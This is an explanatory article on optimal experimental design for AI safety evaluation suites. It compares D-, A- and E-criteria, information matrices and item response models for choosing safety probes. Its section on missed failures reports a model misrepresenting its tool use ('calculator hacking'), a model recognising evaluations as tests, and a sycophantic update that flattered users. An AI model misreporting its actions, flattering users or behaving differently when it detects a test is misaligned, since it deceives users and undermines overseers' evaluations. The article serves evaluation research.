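# Optimal experimental design for AI safety evaluation suites: average information or worst-direction coverage

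## What a safety evaluation suite measures and how it misses failures

Optimal experimental design is the branch of statistics for choosing which measurements to make when there is no time or money to make them all. Its early problems came from physics and from fitting curves to data. The Danish statistician Kirstine Smith proposed optimal designs for polynomial curves in 1918. Designers of tests for people later adopted the same methods, and more recently researchers have used them to test language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

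A company about to release a language model wants to know how it will misbehave. It can test thousands of prompts, perhaps a million, but the public will type in billions. One way to choose the prompts, taken from optimal design, is to maximise average information by picking the tests that make the overall picture as precise as possible. Another is worst-direction coverage, which starts by finding the aspect of behaviour that the tests measure worst and improving the measurement of that. A sceptic of both would spend part of the budget looking for behaviour that the statistical model has no variable for. A safety suite should be judged by how many failures it leaves undetected, and it is far from obvious that the most precise suite will leave the fewest.

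### Suites, red teams and their budgets

A behavioural safety suite is a collection of probes that evaluators put to a language model. A probe, which psychologists call an "item", is one test input with a scoring rule. In AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests, each request is an input, and a text match marks refusals as safe. In OR-Bench-Hard, the requests are harmless but look harmful, so a refusal counts as a failure. Anthropic tests political even-handedness with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, each pair asking for the same thing from opposite sides. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) says that suites across the industry generally mix synthetic prompts, handwritten prompts and prompts from real conversations, and that developers pick them for being difficult, severe or adversarial.

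Red-teaming is a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system, according to *artificial intelligence red-teaming*, a glossary entry from NIST, the US standards agency. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) names adaptation as its key advantage over benchmarks, because a red team can see what nearly worked and build the next attack on it. Evaluators who run a suite usually want to know how often a behavior occurs across a population of inputs, while a red team tries to make it occur at all. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) also draws this contrast in sorting the research. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, notes that a reproduced harmful output is strong evidence that the language model can produce it, while clean replies, however many, leave the question open. However, a successful attack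 does not show how often the model would produce such an output.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) observes that automated red-teaming overlaps with benchmarking, and cites Anthropic's description of red-teaming as a qualitative precursor to automated, quantitative evaluation. This division of labour is sensible, with people finding a new failure and evaluators then writing probes to measure it.

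Both activities have limited budgets. Every probe uses tokens, and a person or another program has to grade the reply. Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, found that the average question from one table-reasoning test cost 60 times as much to run as a question about world religions. A red-team budget is a fixed number of attempts, hours or tokens, and it can be very large. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI dedicated over 700,000 Nvidia A100-equivalent GPU hours to an automated search for universal jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a language model's refusals on many requests at once), in addition to testing by human experts. Ordinary evaluation sets still contain only hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models receive billions a day, according to Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) in *Forecasting Rare Language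 Model Behaviors*.

### A statistical model of safe and unsafe replies

The crudest summary of a suite is its pass rate, which treats every probe alike. Item response theory, which psychometricians developed for testing people, explains each result by a trait of the test-taker and some properties of the question. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, carry it over by treating language models as test-takers and safe replies as correct answers. Their formula, the two-parameter logistic model, is

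P(safe reply) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ (theta) is a latent dimension, which is an unobserved trait (such as strictness in refusing) that evaluators infer from replies to many probes. A probe's difficulty b is measured on the same scale, and a language model with θ equal to b has an even chance of passing. The discrimination a sets how sharply that chance changes as θ moves past b. For example, a language model two units above a probe's difficulty passes 88% of the time if a = 1 and 99.8% of the time if a = 3.

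To fit the formula, researchers run many language models on many probes and look for the traits, difficulties and discriminations that best reproduce the resulting table of passes and failures. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did this with 192 language models and 5,255 probes from eight benchmarks. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) did the same for six benchmarks, whose subjects include bioweapon assistance. In the larger study, discriminations varied roughly tenfold within every benchmark, so some probes separate language models far better than others in the same benchmark.

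One θ is a poor description of safety. A language model that refuses everything in sight is very strict and may still get its facts wrong. The multidimensional version therefore gives each language model several latent dimensions, and gives each probe a loading vector k that records how strongly the result depends on each of them. In the form that Krumdick and colleagues use,

P(safe reply) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(k·θ − b)))

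where θ is now a list of numbers and k·θ is a weighted sum, k₁θ₁ + k₂θ₂ in the case of two dimensions. A probe with k = (1, 0) depends on the first dimension alone; one with k = (0.6, 0.8) depends on a blend. Any weighted combination of the dimensions is a direction, including combinations that no probe happens to follow, such as the difference between two traits.

The dimensions come from the probe results used to fit the statistical model (Fonseca Rivera and colleagues settled on three). If none of those probes tested a behaviour, the statistical model has no dimension for it.

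### The information matrix

Evaluators learn very little from a reply they could have predicted. Fisher information quantifies this. With one latent dimension θ, a probe with pass probability p contributes a²p(1−p), which peaks when p is one half. At p = 0.99, the contribution is about one twenty-fifth of the peak. *Components of the item selection algorithm in computerized adaptive testing* gives the same formula for human exams, apart from a scaling constant, and describes the oldest rule for adaptive testing: after each answer, ask the question with the most information at the current estimate of θ. Because p depends on θ, which is what the test is meant to measure, evaluators can only calculate information at a guessed value of θ.

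With several dimensions the contribution becomes a matrix:

a²p(1−p) · kkᵀ

The term kkᵀ is a square matrix whose entry in row i and column j is kᵢ times kⱼ. Suppose there are two dimensions, strictness in refusing and truthfulness, and a probe has a = 1, k = (1, 0) and p = 0.5. Then kkᵀ has a 1 in its top left corner and zeros elsewhere, and the number multiplying it is 1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The probe therefore adds a matrix with rows (0.25, 0) and (0, 0), which means it provides 0.25 units of information about strictness and none about truthfulness.

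Information adds up across probes, so a hundred such probes give 25 units about strictness and still none about truthfulness. Adding four probes with k = (0, 1) and otherwise the same values gives a total, the suite's information matrix M, with rows (25, 0) and (0, 1). Its inverse has rows (0.04, 0) and (0, 1). By the Cramér–Rao bound, the variances of any unbiased estimates of the two traits are at least the diagonal entries of that inverse, 0.04 and 1. The standard errors are therefore at least 0.2 for strictness and 1 for truthfulness. For any other direction, given by a unit vector u, the bound on the variance is uᵀM⁻¹u. The D-, A- and E-criteria of optimal design each reduce M to one number that an evaluator can optimise.

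Adding up information across items assumes that the items are locally independent. *A genetic algorithm for optimal assembly of pairwise forced-choice questionnaires*, which concerns questionnaires for people, defines local independence this way: given the latent traits, the result on one item gives no further information about the result on another. Safety suites can easily violate this assumption. The formula counts fifty rewordings of one jailbreak as fifty probes, but an evaluator learns little after the first few, so the matrix overstates the precision.

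Information measures how precisely the replies let us estimate θ, not how many failures they reveal. This difference matters more for safety than for exams. A probe that a language model passes 99 times in 100 is almost worthless by this measure, yet the hundredth reply may be the one that hurts somebody. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues reasonably dropped probes on which every language model got the same mark, because such probes cannot tell the models apart, but this rule would also drop a probe that every model failed.

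### Four kinds of missed failure

A missed failure is an unsafe behaviour that occurs in use after the suite did not reveal it. This section separates four kinds because their remedies differ.

The mildest case is a *thin direction*: the suite has probes there, but too few. Truthfulness is thin in the worked example, where four probes leave a standard error of at least 1. If the scale follows the common convention that language models as a group have a standard deviation of 1 on each trait, that error is at least as large as the standard deviation across models, and an evaluator could mistake a distinctly untruthful model for an ordinary one. Using sixteen probes instead of four would halve the error. Fixing a thin direction takes no new ideas, but evaluators need a reason to move probes into it.

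An *empty direction* is a direction in the statistical model that no probe measures. If every probe loads only on strictness, truthfulness is empty and the information matrix has no inverse. If every probe instead has loadings of (0.6, 0.8) on strictness and truthfulness, both traits look covered, but the direction (0.8, −0.6) receives no information, so a language model that is very strict and rather untruthful can look the same as one that is average on both. Evaluators can find such gaps from the loadings before running any probes. They can also miss them, because estimation software commonly adds a prior, an assumption about typical values, and so produces an estimate even in an empty direction. Krumdick and colleagues base their prior on the average and the correlations of language models already measured. That is reasonable when data are scarce, but in an empty direction the estimate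 is a guess based on how other language models behaved, and it appears in the same column as the real measurements.

An *unmodelled behaviour* is a failure for which the statistical model has no dimension, so the information matrix can look excellent even though the suite cannot detect the failure. The best-documented case is an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT markedly sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the offline evaluations generally looked good and that the small group of users who tried the update liked it, though some expert testers felt that something was slightly off. No evaluation in the release process tracked sycophancy, and the company launched the update, then began to withdraw it within days. Sycophancy was already a known concept, and OpenAI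 had research under way on related problems. Whether a gap is an unmodelled behaviour or an empty direction depends on the data used to fit the statistical model. If evaluators had fitted a model to data that included sycophancy, this gap would have been visible as an empty direction.

Williams and colleagues report a stranger example, "calculator hacking", in which GPT-5.1 used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Few people would have thought to write a probe for that. Williams and colleagues show in retrospect that regenerating replies to real past conversations and auditing the results would have exposed it before release. They also asked GPT-5.2 to classify its own transcripts. It labeled as tests at least 98.9% of those from every group of traditional evaluations, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. The usual two-parameter formula has no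 term for a language model that acts differently when it classifies a conversation as a test, so no choice of probes within that formula addresses the problem.

The last kind is the *rare trigger*, a failure so infrequent that the probes run did not set it off. The same prompt can produce a safe reply on one attempt and an unsafe reply on another. Jones and colleagues found many prompts, including jailbreaks that seem not to work, with a small but real probability of eliciting the harmful behaviour. A prompt that fails 5% of the time has a 0.95³, or 86%, chance of showing no failure in three attempts, so three samples cannot reliably distinguish it from a robust prompt. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) used three samples per prompt to mirror standard practice. Even for the worst language model, with 31.9% of replies failing,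 about two thirds of the prompts showed no failure.

Chance also affects which prompts the suite contains. If each prompt independently has probability p of producing a failure, a suite of n prompts finds none with probability (1−p)ⁿ. Kaur calculates that at a failure rate of 1%, 299 prompts keep the risk of missing the failure below 5%. At a rate of 0.1%, AdvBench's 520 prompts would miss it 59% of the time. The number of prompts needed grows in proportion to the failure's rarity and soon exceeds any realistic budget. In an example from Williams and colleagues, a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million. A suite can also miss a real failure for two reasons at once. Calculator hacking occurred in about 35 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies, so a random sample of 1,000 conversations would have contained no instance about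 70% of the time, even if the auditor had known what to look for.

The optimality criteria for choosing probes work on the information matrix, so they can directly target directions where the suite has little or no information. They can affect unmodelled behaviours and rare triggers only incidentally, and might do harm if they draw the budget away from odd probes or probes that nearly always get a safe response. No published study appears to have compared the criteria on failures that a safety suite had missed. Most of the evidence is indirect and comes from the testing of people, software testing and language-model benchmarks, where the usual measure of success is how well a short test reproduces the score of a long one. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues point out that a short test can match the full benchmark perfectly without showing that the benchmark predicts safety in deployment.

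## How the D-, A- and E-criteria divide a fixed number of tests

Suppose an evaluator can run 100 probes to measure two latent dimensions, strictness in refusing and truthfulness, and must decide how many to use for each. Strictness probes load only on strictness and have a discrimination of 2, while truthfulness probes load only on truthfulness and have a discrimination of 1. If the language model has an even chance of passing each probe, the formula a²p(1−p) gives 1 unit of information for a strictness probe and 0.25 for a truthfulness probe.

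With n₁ strictness probes and n₂ truthfulness probes, the information matrix M has n₁ and n₂/4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the variances of the two estimates are about 1/n₁ and 4/n₂. Moving a probe from one kind to the other shrinks one variance and enlarges the other, so the evaluator needs a rule for trading them off. Optimality criteria are such rules, and they lead to quite different splits even on a problem this small.

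### Three answers to one problem

D-optimality maximises the determinant of M. Since M is diagonal, its determinant is the product of its diagonal entries, n₁ × n₂/4. The total number of tests is fixed, so this product is largest when n₁ and n₂ are equal. The D split is therefore 50/50, with variances of 0.02 for strictness and 0.08 for truthfulness.

A-optimality minimises the trace of M⁻¹, which is the sum of the variances, here 1/n₁ + 4/n₂. Minimising their average gives the same split, because the number of dimensions is fixed. Replacing a truthfulness probe with a strictness probe lowers the first term by about 1/n₁² and raises the second by about 4/n₂². These amounts are equal at the best split, so n₂ = 2n₁. In whole probes, that is 33 for strictness and 67 for truthfulness, with variances of 0.03 and 0.06.

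E-optimality maximises the smallest eigenvalue of M, which is the precision in the worst-measured direction. Here the eigenvalues are n₁ and n₂/4. If one is smaller, the evaluator can raise it by moving probes to that direction, so the best split makes them equal. This requires n₂ = 4n₁, a 20/80 split, and gives both directions a variance of 0.05.

| Criterion | Strictness / truthfulness probes | Variances | Determinant of M | Sum of variances | Largest variance |
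|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 50 / 50 | 0.02 and 0.08 | 625 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| A | 33 / 67 | 0.03 and 0.06 | 553 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| E | 20 / 80 | 0.05 and 0.05 | 400 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

An evaluator who uses the D split needs 160 probes to reduce the largest variance to 0.05, compared with 100 under the E split. An evaluator who uses the E split needs 125 probes to reach a determinant of 625, compared with 100 under the D split. In this example, the D split therefore does worse on the E-criterion than the E split does on the D-criterion.

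Each criterion also minimizes a different measure of the 95% confidence ellipsoid, a region around the estimates built so that it contains the true values 95% of the time. D-optimality minimizes the ellipsoid's volume (its area in two dimensions), A-optimality minimizes the average squared axis length, and E-optimality minimizes the longest axis. The axis lengths are proportional to the square roots of the eigenvalues of M⁻¹. In the two-dimensional case here, the D split gives an ellipse that extends 0.35 either way in strictness and 0.69 in truthfulness, with an area of 0.75. The E split gives a circle of radius 0.55 and area 0.94.

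The choice between the D- and A-criteria often depends on what the evaluator will report. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) addresses which comparisons of language models to label. Its main method is A-optimal because the A-criterion targets a short confidence interval for each score separately, and it gives a D-optimal alternative for people who care about all the scores jointly.

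All three criteria penalise a small eigenvalue. D-optimality ranks designs by the geometric mean of the eigenvalues, A-optimality by their harmonic mean and E-optimality by their minimum, so the penalty gets harsher in that order. The arithmetic mean, which is proportional to the trace of M, has no such penalty. An evaluator who maximised the trace would run 100 strictness probes and no truthfulness probes, since each strictness probe adds more to the total. One of the selection methods in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* ranks probes by their total Fisher information across language models that researchers have already measured. This is reasonable with one latent dimension, because M is a single number and D, A and E all agree. Extending the method to several dimensions by ranking probes by trace could leave one dimension without any probes.

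The letters stand for determinant, average and eigenvalue. Kirstine Smith's 1918 designs were meant to limit the largest error in a fitted curve. In 1943 Abraham Wald introduced formal measures of a design's efficiency and used them to explain why Latin squares worked well in farm experiments. Sylvain Ehrenfeld proposed the eigenvalue criterion in 1955. The lettering comes from Jack Kiefer, according to the survey *Optimal experimental design* (Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk, 2024).

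### Why the answers differ

Each probe that the evaluator moves from strictness to truthfulness loses three quarters of its information. Without that loss, the three criteria would choose the same division. Yu, Zhao and Zhu (2026) prove in *Design-Driven Inference for Online Experiments* that when the total information is fixed, spreading it equally over all directions is A-, D- and E-optimal at once. Experiments that switch each factor between two levels meet this condition because every run contributes the same total. Pools of safety probes do not meet it, because information depends on the square of the discrimination. Discriminations within a benchmark vary tenfold, so one probe can provide a hundred times as much information as another.

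The criteria can give very different splits. If each truthfulness probe gave only 0.01 units of information, the D split would still be 50/50, but the A split would be 9/91 and the E split 1/99. Under the D split, strictness would have a variance of 0.02 and truthfulness a variance of 2. Under the E split, both variances would be about 1, which is as large as the variance among language models on the usual scale, so the evaluator would have used 100 probes and learned little about either trait. Neither suite is good, and the sensible response is to write better truthfulness probes.

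The size of the budget, however, does not affect the proportions. *Optimal Experimental Design for the Polynomial Maximization Method* (2026) notes that multiplying M by a constant leaves the optimal design unchanged under every standard criterion. With 1,000 probes, the D-, A- and E-optimal splits are 500/500, 333/667 and 200/800.

### Designing for particular predictions

An evaluator who cares about only one combination of the dimensions can use c-optimality, which minimises the variance of its estimate, cᵀM⁻¹c. If that combination is truthfulness alone, c = (0, 1), the evaluator runs 100 truthfulness probes, gets a variance of 0.04 and learns nothing about strictness.

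V-optimality minimises the average prediction variance over a stated set of target tests. For a target with loadings k, the variance of the predicted k·θ is kᵀM⁻¹k. Suppose nine targets in ten load on strictness and the tenth on truthfulness, all with loadings of length 1. The evaluator then minimises 0.9/n₁ + 0.1 × 4/n₂, which gives a 60/40 split. The variance for truthfulness rises to 0.10, higher than under any split in the table. The evaluator chooses the set of targets to represent expected deployment, and V-optimality gives no weight to anything missing from that set.

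I-optimality is a similar criterion that averages over a region instead of a list. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) uses a version of it to choose which language models to evaluate, rather than which probes to run. The aim is to estimate how the attainable benchmark score depends on computing power, and using about 20% of the evaluation budget gives nearly the same estimates as the full data.

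G-optimality, which is essentially Smith's criterion, minimises the largest prediction variance over all the available probes. It is equivalent to D-optimality, although it resembles E-optimality in minimising a maximum.

### The equivalence theorem

Kiefer and Wolfowitz (1960), in *The Equivalence of Two Extremum Problems*, proved this in four pages. They describe a design by the share of the budget that goes to each probe. Let M now be the average information per probe, and write the information from a probe x as f(x)f(x)ᵀ. Its prediction variance, in standardised units, is

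d(x) = f(x)ᵀM⁻¹f(x)

By the theorem, three conditions are equivalent: the design maximises the determinant of M, it minimises the largest d(x) over the available probes, and that largest value equals the number of dimensions.

The average of d(x) over the probes in a design, weighted by each probe's share of the budget, always equals the number of dimensions. The largest value of d(x) therefore can't be lower than that, so a design that meets the third condition has made the largest value as small as possible.

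The 50/50 split passes the check. Its M has 0.5 and 0.125 on the diagonal. A strictness probe has f = (1, 0), so d = 1/0.5 = 2. A truthfulness probe has f = (0, 0.5), so d = 0.25/0.125 = 2. Both values equal the number of dimensions, so the design is D-optimal. For the 20/80 split, the same calculation gives 5 and 1.25. The average is still 2 (0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1.25), but the maximum is 5, so this split fails. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) explains that the theorem is useful in practice because a statistician can verify a proposed design this way without comparing it with every other design.

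D-optimality is therefore a worst-case criterion too. It takes the worst case over the probes the evaluator has, while E-optimality takes it over every direction of unit length, as if an opponent could choose the direction after seeing the suite. The log-odds of passing a probe are a(k·θ − b), so their variance is a² times the variance of k·θ. This variance is 0.08 for both kinds of probe under the D split, but 0.20 for strictness probes and 0.05 for truthfulness probes under the E split. The D split leaves truthfulness poorly estimated because the truthfulness probes in the pool discriminate so weakly that the error has little effect on their predicted results.

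Users may ask questions with higher discrimination than those in the pool. If a behaviour in deployment depended on truthfulness with a discrimination of 2, the variance of its predicted log-odds would be 0.32 under the D split and 0.20 under the E split. D-optimality limits prediction variance only for questions in the pool, so whether it is good enough depends on how closely the pool resembles real use.

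Kiefer and Wolfowitz also note that a D-optimal design with exactly as many distinct points as dimensions divides the budget equally among those points. The D split therefore stayed at 50/50 when the truthfulness probes became nearly useless.

### Changing the units

The unit of truthfulness is arbitrary. If a second team measures it in units twice as large, every truthfulness score halves. The probes and replies are the same, but a truthfulness probe now gives 1 unit of information instead of 0.25, and the A and E splits both move to 50/50. The D split does not change, because the new unit multiplies the determinant of every possible split by the same factor. Huan and colleagues state that D-optimal designs remain optimal under any invertible linear change of the parameters, while designs from the other criteria generally do not. G-optimal designs also remain optimal, by the equivalence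 theorem, as do c- and V-optimal designs if the evaluator re-expresses the target in the new parameters.

Rotating the latent dimensions, which replaces them with perpendicular combinations of the originals, does not affect the D-, A- or E-criterion. This is helpful because the data often do not determine the rotation.

Setting the standard deviation across language models to 1 makes the unit depend on which language models are in the sample. If the team added enough language models of similar truthfulness to halve the spread, the unit would halve too. Each truthfulness probe would then give 0.0625 units of information, and the E split would go from 20/80 to 6/94, even though the language model under test had not changed. mogp-emulator's *Alternatives*, a guide to design criteria in the documentation of a statistical toolkit, recommends the trace criterion where the parameters have clear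 meanings. The same advice suits E-optimality. An evaluator using either criterion would do well to choose units deliberately, for instance so that an error of one unit is about equally harmful on every dimension.

### Guessing the answer before the test

Everything so far assumed an even chance of passing. A linear model wouldn't need this assumption, because its M does not depend on the unknown parameters, but with the logistic formula the evaluator has to guess θ to plan the tests.

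A bad guess can leave one variance far larger than planned. If the language model is two units stricter than the evaluator assumed, it passes 98% of the strictness probes, and each one gives 0.07 units of information instead of 1. The E split, planned to make both variances 0.05, then leaves strictness with a variance of 0.71. Had the evaluator known the true strictness, the E split would have been 78/22, nearly the reverse of the plan. The D split would still have been 50/50, partly because the example is simple. With a realistic pool, a D-optimal design also requires choosing among probes of different difficulty, and that choice depends on θ.

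The crudest approach, local design, plans the tests using a best guess of θ. A better one is to run a few probes, estimate θ, plan the next batch using that estimate, and repeat. Huan and colleagues also describe designing for the least favourable θ in a plausible range, which usually leads to a hard optimisation problem, and averaging the criterion over a prior distribution for θ, which is easier and more common. *Designs for Generalized Linear Models* (2015) gives a form of the equivalence theorem for these averaged criteria, so the theorem can still be used to check whether a design is optimal.

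For a new language model, the natural prior comes from older ones. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* in effect uses such a prior when it sums each probe's information over language models with known scores. The weakness is that new language models differ from old ones, often by being better. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026), citing work by Zhang and colleagues, reports that methods which pick test questions by item response theory or by model confidence degrade when new language models outperform the old, and that random questions combined with regression beat most of these methods.

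### What the criteria report about an empty direction

If the evaluator runs 100 strictness probes and nothing else, the determinant of M is 0, its smallest eigenvalue is 0, and the sum of the variances is infinite, so D, A and E all give the worst possible score. They also give that score when every probe has loadings of (0.6, 0.8), where the gap is less obvious. For 100 such probes with 1 unit of information each, M has 36 and 64 on its diagonal and 48 elsewhere, so its determinant is 36 × 64 − 48² = 0.

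V-optimality penalizes a design for leaving out a direction that no test measures only if one of the target tests depends on that direction, and c-optimality only if the chosen combination does. If the pool contains no truthfulness probes, every possible design gets the same worst score under D, A and E. The evaluator then learns that there is a gap but can no longer use these three criteria to choose among the available probes.

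The usual fix is to add a prior, which makes M invertible again. With a prior variance of 1 on each dimension, the evaluator adds 1 to each diagonal entry of M. The table shows the results when every probe is a strictness probe.

| Quantity | 100 probes, no prior | 100 probes, with prior | 200 probes, with prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determinant (D) | 0 | 101 | 201 |
| Sum of variances (A) | infinite | 1.010 | 1.005 |
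| Smallest eigenvalue (E) | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Doubling the number of strictness probes almost doubles the determinant, so an evaluator who tracks the D-criterion sees steady progress even though truthfulness remains unmeasured. The sum of variances barely changes, and the smallest eigenvalue does not change. Anyone using D-optimality with a prior should therefore also check the smallest eigenvalue, which requires no extra computation.

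A prior can make it optimal to leave a direction untested. When both kinds of probe are available but only three can be run, the Bayesian D-optimal design (the D-criterion with the prior included) uses all three on strictness. With 100 probes the effect nearly vanishes, and the split is about 51/49. The effect could do damage when a small number of probes must cover many dimensions.

### Finding the best set of probes

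Realistic cases have too many possible sets of probes for an evaluator to try them all. For example, there are more than 10²¹³ ways to choose 100 probes from the 5,255 in the item response study by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues.

Exchange algorithms start with any 100 probes, consider every swap of a chosen probe for an unchosen one (about 515,000 swaps here), make the best one and repeat until no swap helps. Valerii Fedorov published the method in 1972 for D-optimality, and later versions save time by accepting any helpful swap as soon as they find it. The search can stop at a design that is not the best, even though no single swap improves it. Huan and colleagues cite proofs that such a design is close to optimal under the D-criterion when probes greatly outnumber dimensions, but can be arbitrarily bad under the A-criterion.

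Greedy algorithms build the set one probe at a time, always adding the one that improves the criterion most. They suit D-optimality because the logarithm of the determinant has diminishing returns, meaning that a probe adds less to a large set than to a small one. When a score with diminishing returns is non-negative and never falls as probes are added, greedy selection achieves at least 63% of the best possible value. Bayesian D-optimality meets these conditions when the probes are locally independent. A-optimality does not always have diminishing returns. Under E-optimality, a greedy search can stall, because at a 20/80 split one more probe of either kind leaves the smallest eigenvalue at 20.

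A third approach gives each probe a fractional weight. D, A and E then become convex problems, which standard software solves to the true optimum. The remaining difficulty is rounding the fractions to whole probes. E-optimality is again harder to handle, because a sampling method that rounds well for D and A provably fails for E, although other rounding methods work for all three.

The convex problem always has an optimal design with at most p(p+1)/2 distinct probes, where p is the number of dimensions. For three dimensions the maximum is six, so the solution may be to run six prompts hundreds of times each. This is efficient if the statistical model is exactly right, but it is a terrible way to find a failure that nobody expected. Capping each probe at one use prevents this repetition. The limit of p(p+1)/2 no longer applies in general if θ is uncertain and the evaluator averages over a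 prior.

Evaluators can add other constraints. *The Statistical Compass* distinguishes designs that treat one goal as a hard requirement from designs that combine two goals in a weighted score. In the 100-probe example, the evaluator could maximise the determinant subject to no variance exceeding 0.06. That requires at least 67 truthfulness probes, so the best split is 33/67, the same as the A split. When probes differ in cost, a common heuristic is to choose greedily by improvement per dollar.

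### Classical designs applied to prompts

In 2026 several groups used designs of this kind on language models in the traditional way, varying features of the prompt or the system as agronomists vary fertiliser and irrigation in a field trial. They fitted linear models, so they needed no provisional estimate of θ. They measured the quality of answers, not safety.

*Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), a plan published before data collection, concerns systems in which a language model answers from documents fetched by a search component. Eight design choices, such as which embedding model to use, give 30,720 possible configurations. The plan uses Fedorov's exchange method to pick a D-optimal set of 242 of them, less than 1%.

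Yu and colleagues varied four features of a prompt that asked a DeepSeek model to prove a result in statistics. With two levels per feature and eight replies per combination, they collected 128 replies. Using a balanced design, they needed half of these to conclude that two of the features, the position of the role description and the inclusion of formulas, had too small an effect to matter. Three competing procedures were still inconclusive after all 128. Those procedures also used different statistical tests, so not all of the advantage comes from the design. The experiment covered only one exercise.

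The most informative comparison is by Xie, Lekivetz and Deng (2026), in *TCARD*. They took 15 instructions that people add to prompts, such as telling the model to think step by step, and allowed exactly three per prompt, which gives 455 possible prompts. They limited each design to 21 of these. They ran each selected prompt with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight language model, on the same 200 school mathematics problems and estimated the effect of every instruction. Their own criterion, which they relate to Bayesian D-optimality, balances how often each instruction and each pair of instructions appears.

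Of the three designs that Xie and colleagues tuned, one identified three instructions whose effects held up in two separate analyses, another identified four, and the third identified none. A random design identified one. A greedy design identified none, and its least precise estimate had a standard error more than seven times that of its most precise. Xie and colleagues then tested the rankings on fresh problems. The three instructions that the random design ranked best raised accuracy by 1.1 percentage points (standard error 1.3), compared with 1.8 points (standard error 1.6) for the best tuned design. The three that it ranked worst lowered accuracy by 6.7 points, one of the largest drops for any design. The optimised designs mostly gave more evenly precise estimates, but choosing the 21 prompts at random worked about as well for predicting which instructions would help or harm accuracy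 on new problems.

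## The case for maximising average information

Language models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks for *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*. Less than a quarter of the possible scores existed, but in the largest complete blocks of the table, two latent dimensions explained over 90% of the variation among models. Using scores from five benchmarks, they could predict a model's other public scores with a median error of 3.93 points.

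The case for average information starts from this redundancy. If hundreds of probes measure nearly the same thing, an evaluator learns little more from running them all than from running the few that best predict the rest. The savings add up because developers run the same benchmarks many times before a release, to track training and to compare checkpoints (versions of a language model saved at different points in training). An evaluator who cuts the cost of a suite by 99% can test a hundred checkpoints for what one used to cost, and can notice that a language model has become less safe soon after the change in training that caused it. The evaluator could also spend the savings on probes for behaviour that the suite did not cover.

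### Predicting 112 tasks from 16 probes

Krumdick and colleagues provide the best evidence that a few probes can do this. They ran each of 65 language models from 26 organisations on the same 109,564 items from 163 tasks, including mathematics, coding and reading comprehension. They repeated the experiment over 20 random splits of the models, each with 55 for training and 10 for testing.

They estimated each item's difficulty, discrimination and loadings from the answers of the 55, then treated each of the other 10 as a new arrival. In the main comparison, they chose its probes one at a time from 16 tasks and predicted its accuracy on 112 others. Their statistical model had three latent dimensions, including a general ability that affects every item. In a separate analysis of the same data, a single factor explained almost 70% of the variance.

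After 16 probes, the predictions for the 112 tasks were off by less than 7 percentage points on average. After 128 probes, the average error was still just under 6 points, so most of the benefit came from the first 16.

The 112 tasks were new only to the language model under test. The 55 training models had already answered every item in them, which is how the researchers knew the loadings. The method can therefore predict a new language model's results only on tests that other models have already taken.

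### How the rule scores a probe

Krumdick and colleagues chose probes by V-optimality, taking the items of the tasks they wanted to predict as the targets. At each step they gave every available probe a score and ran the one with the highest:

score = w a² · cᵀTc / (1 + w a² · kᵀc), where c = Ck and w = p(1−p)

As before, a is the probe's discrimination, k its loading vector and p the chance that the language model passes it. C is the inverse of the information matrix so far, so its diagonal holds the current variances of the latent dimensions. T is the sum of a²kkᵀ over all the target items, so it is large in directions that many of them depend on strongly.

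The score is the amount by which a probe should reduce the total variance of the predicted log-odds on the targets, which is the trace of TC. A probe adds w a² kkᵀ to the information matrix. By a standard identity for matrix inverses, this reduces C by w a² ccᵀ / (1 + w a² kᵀc). Multiplying this reduction by T and taking the trace gives the formula for the score. After each reply, the evaluator re-estimates θ, updates C and every p, and scores the remaining probes again.

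Return to the example with strictness and truthfulness, where strictness probes have a discrimination of 2 and truthfulness probes a discrimination of 1. Suppose that across earlier language models each trait has a variance of 1 and the two have a correlation of 0.8. The evaluator wants to predict only a truthfulness test, so T has a 1 in its bottom right corner and zeros elsewhere. If the language model has an even chance on every probe, the scores are:

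- Strictness probe: w a² = 1 and c = (1, 0.8), so the score is 0.64 / 2 = 0.32.
- Truthfulness probe: w a² = 0.25 and c = (0.8, 1), so the score is 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.20.

The best first probe for predicting truthfulness is a strictness probe, because it discriminates so much better than a truthfulness probe that its indirect evidence is more informative. If strictness and truthfulness were uncorrelated, a strictness probe would score zero. If the chances stay even, the second probe is also a strictness probe, and the third is a truthfulness probe.

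This small example shows most of the argument for maximising average information, and also the main danger of doing so. A developer might train a language model heavily to refuse requests and neglect its truthfulness. The model's first two results would then make it look truthful, because earlier strict models usually were. No number of strictness probes could settle whether it was truthful, because the variance for truthfulness would stay above 0.36.

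Krumdick and colleagues divided each probe's score by the average number of tokens that the training models had used on it. This cut the tokens needed to reach a 7-point error from 141,000 to 22,000. Random selection needed almost 400,000. Running only the probes that used the fewest tokens worked much worse than weighing information against token use.

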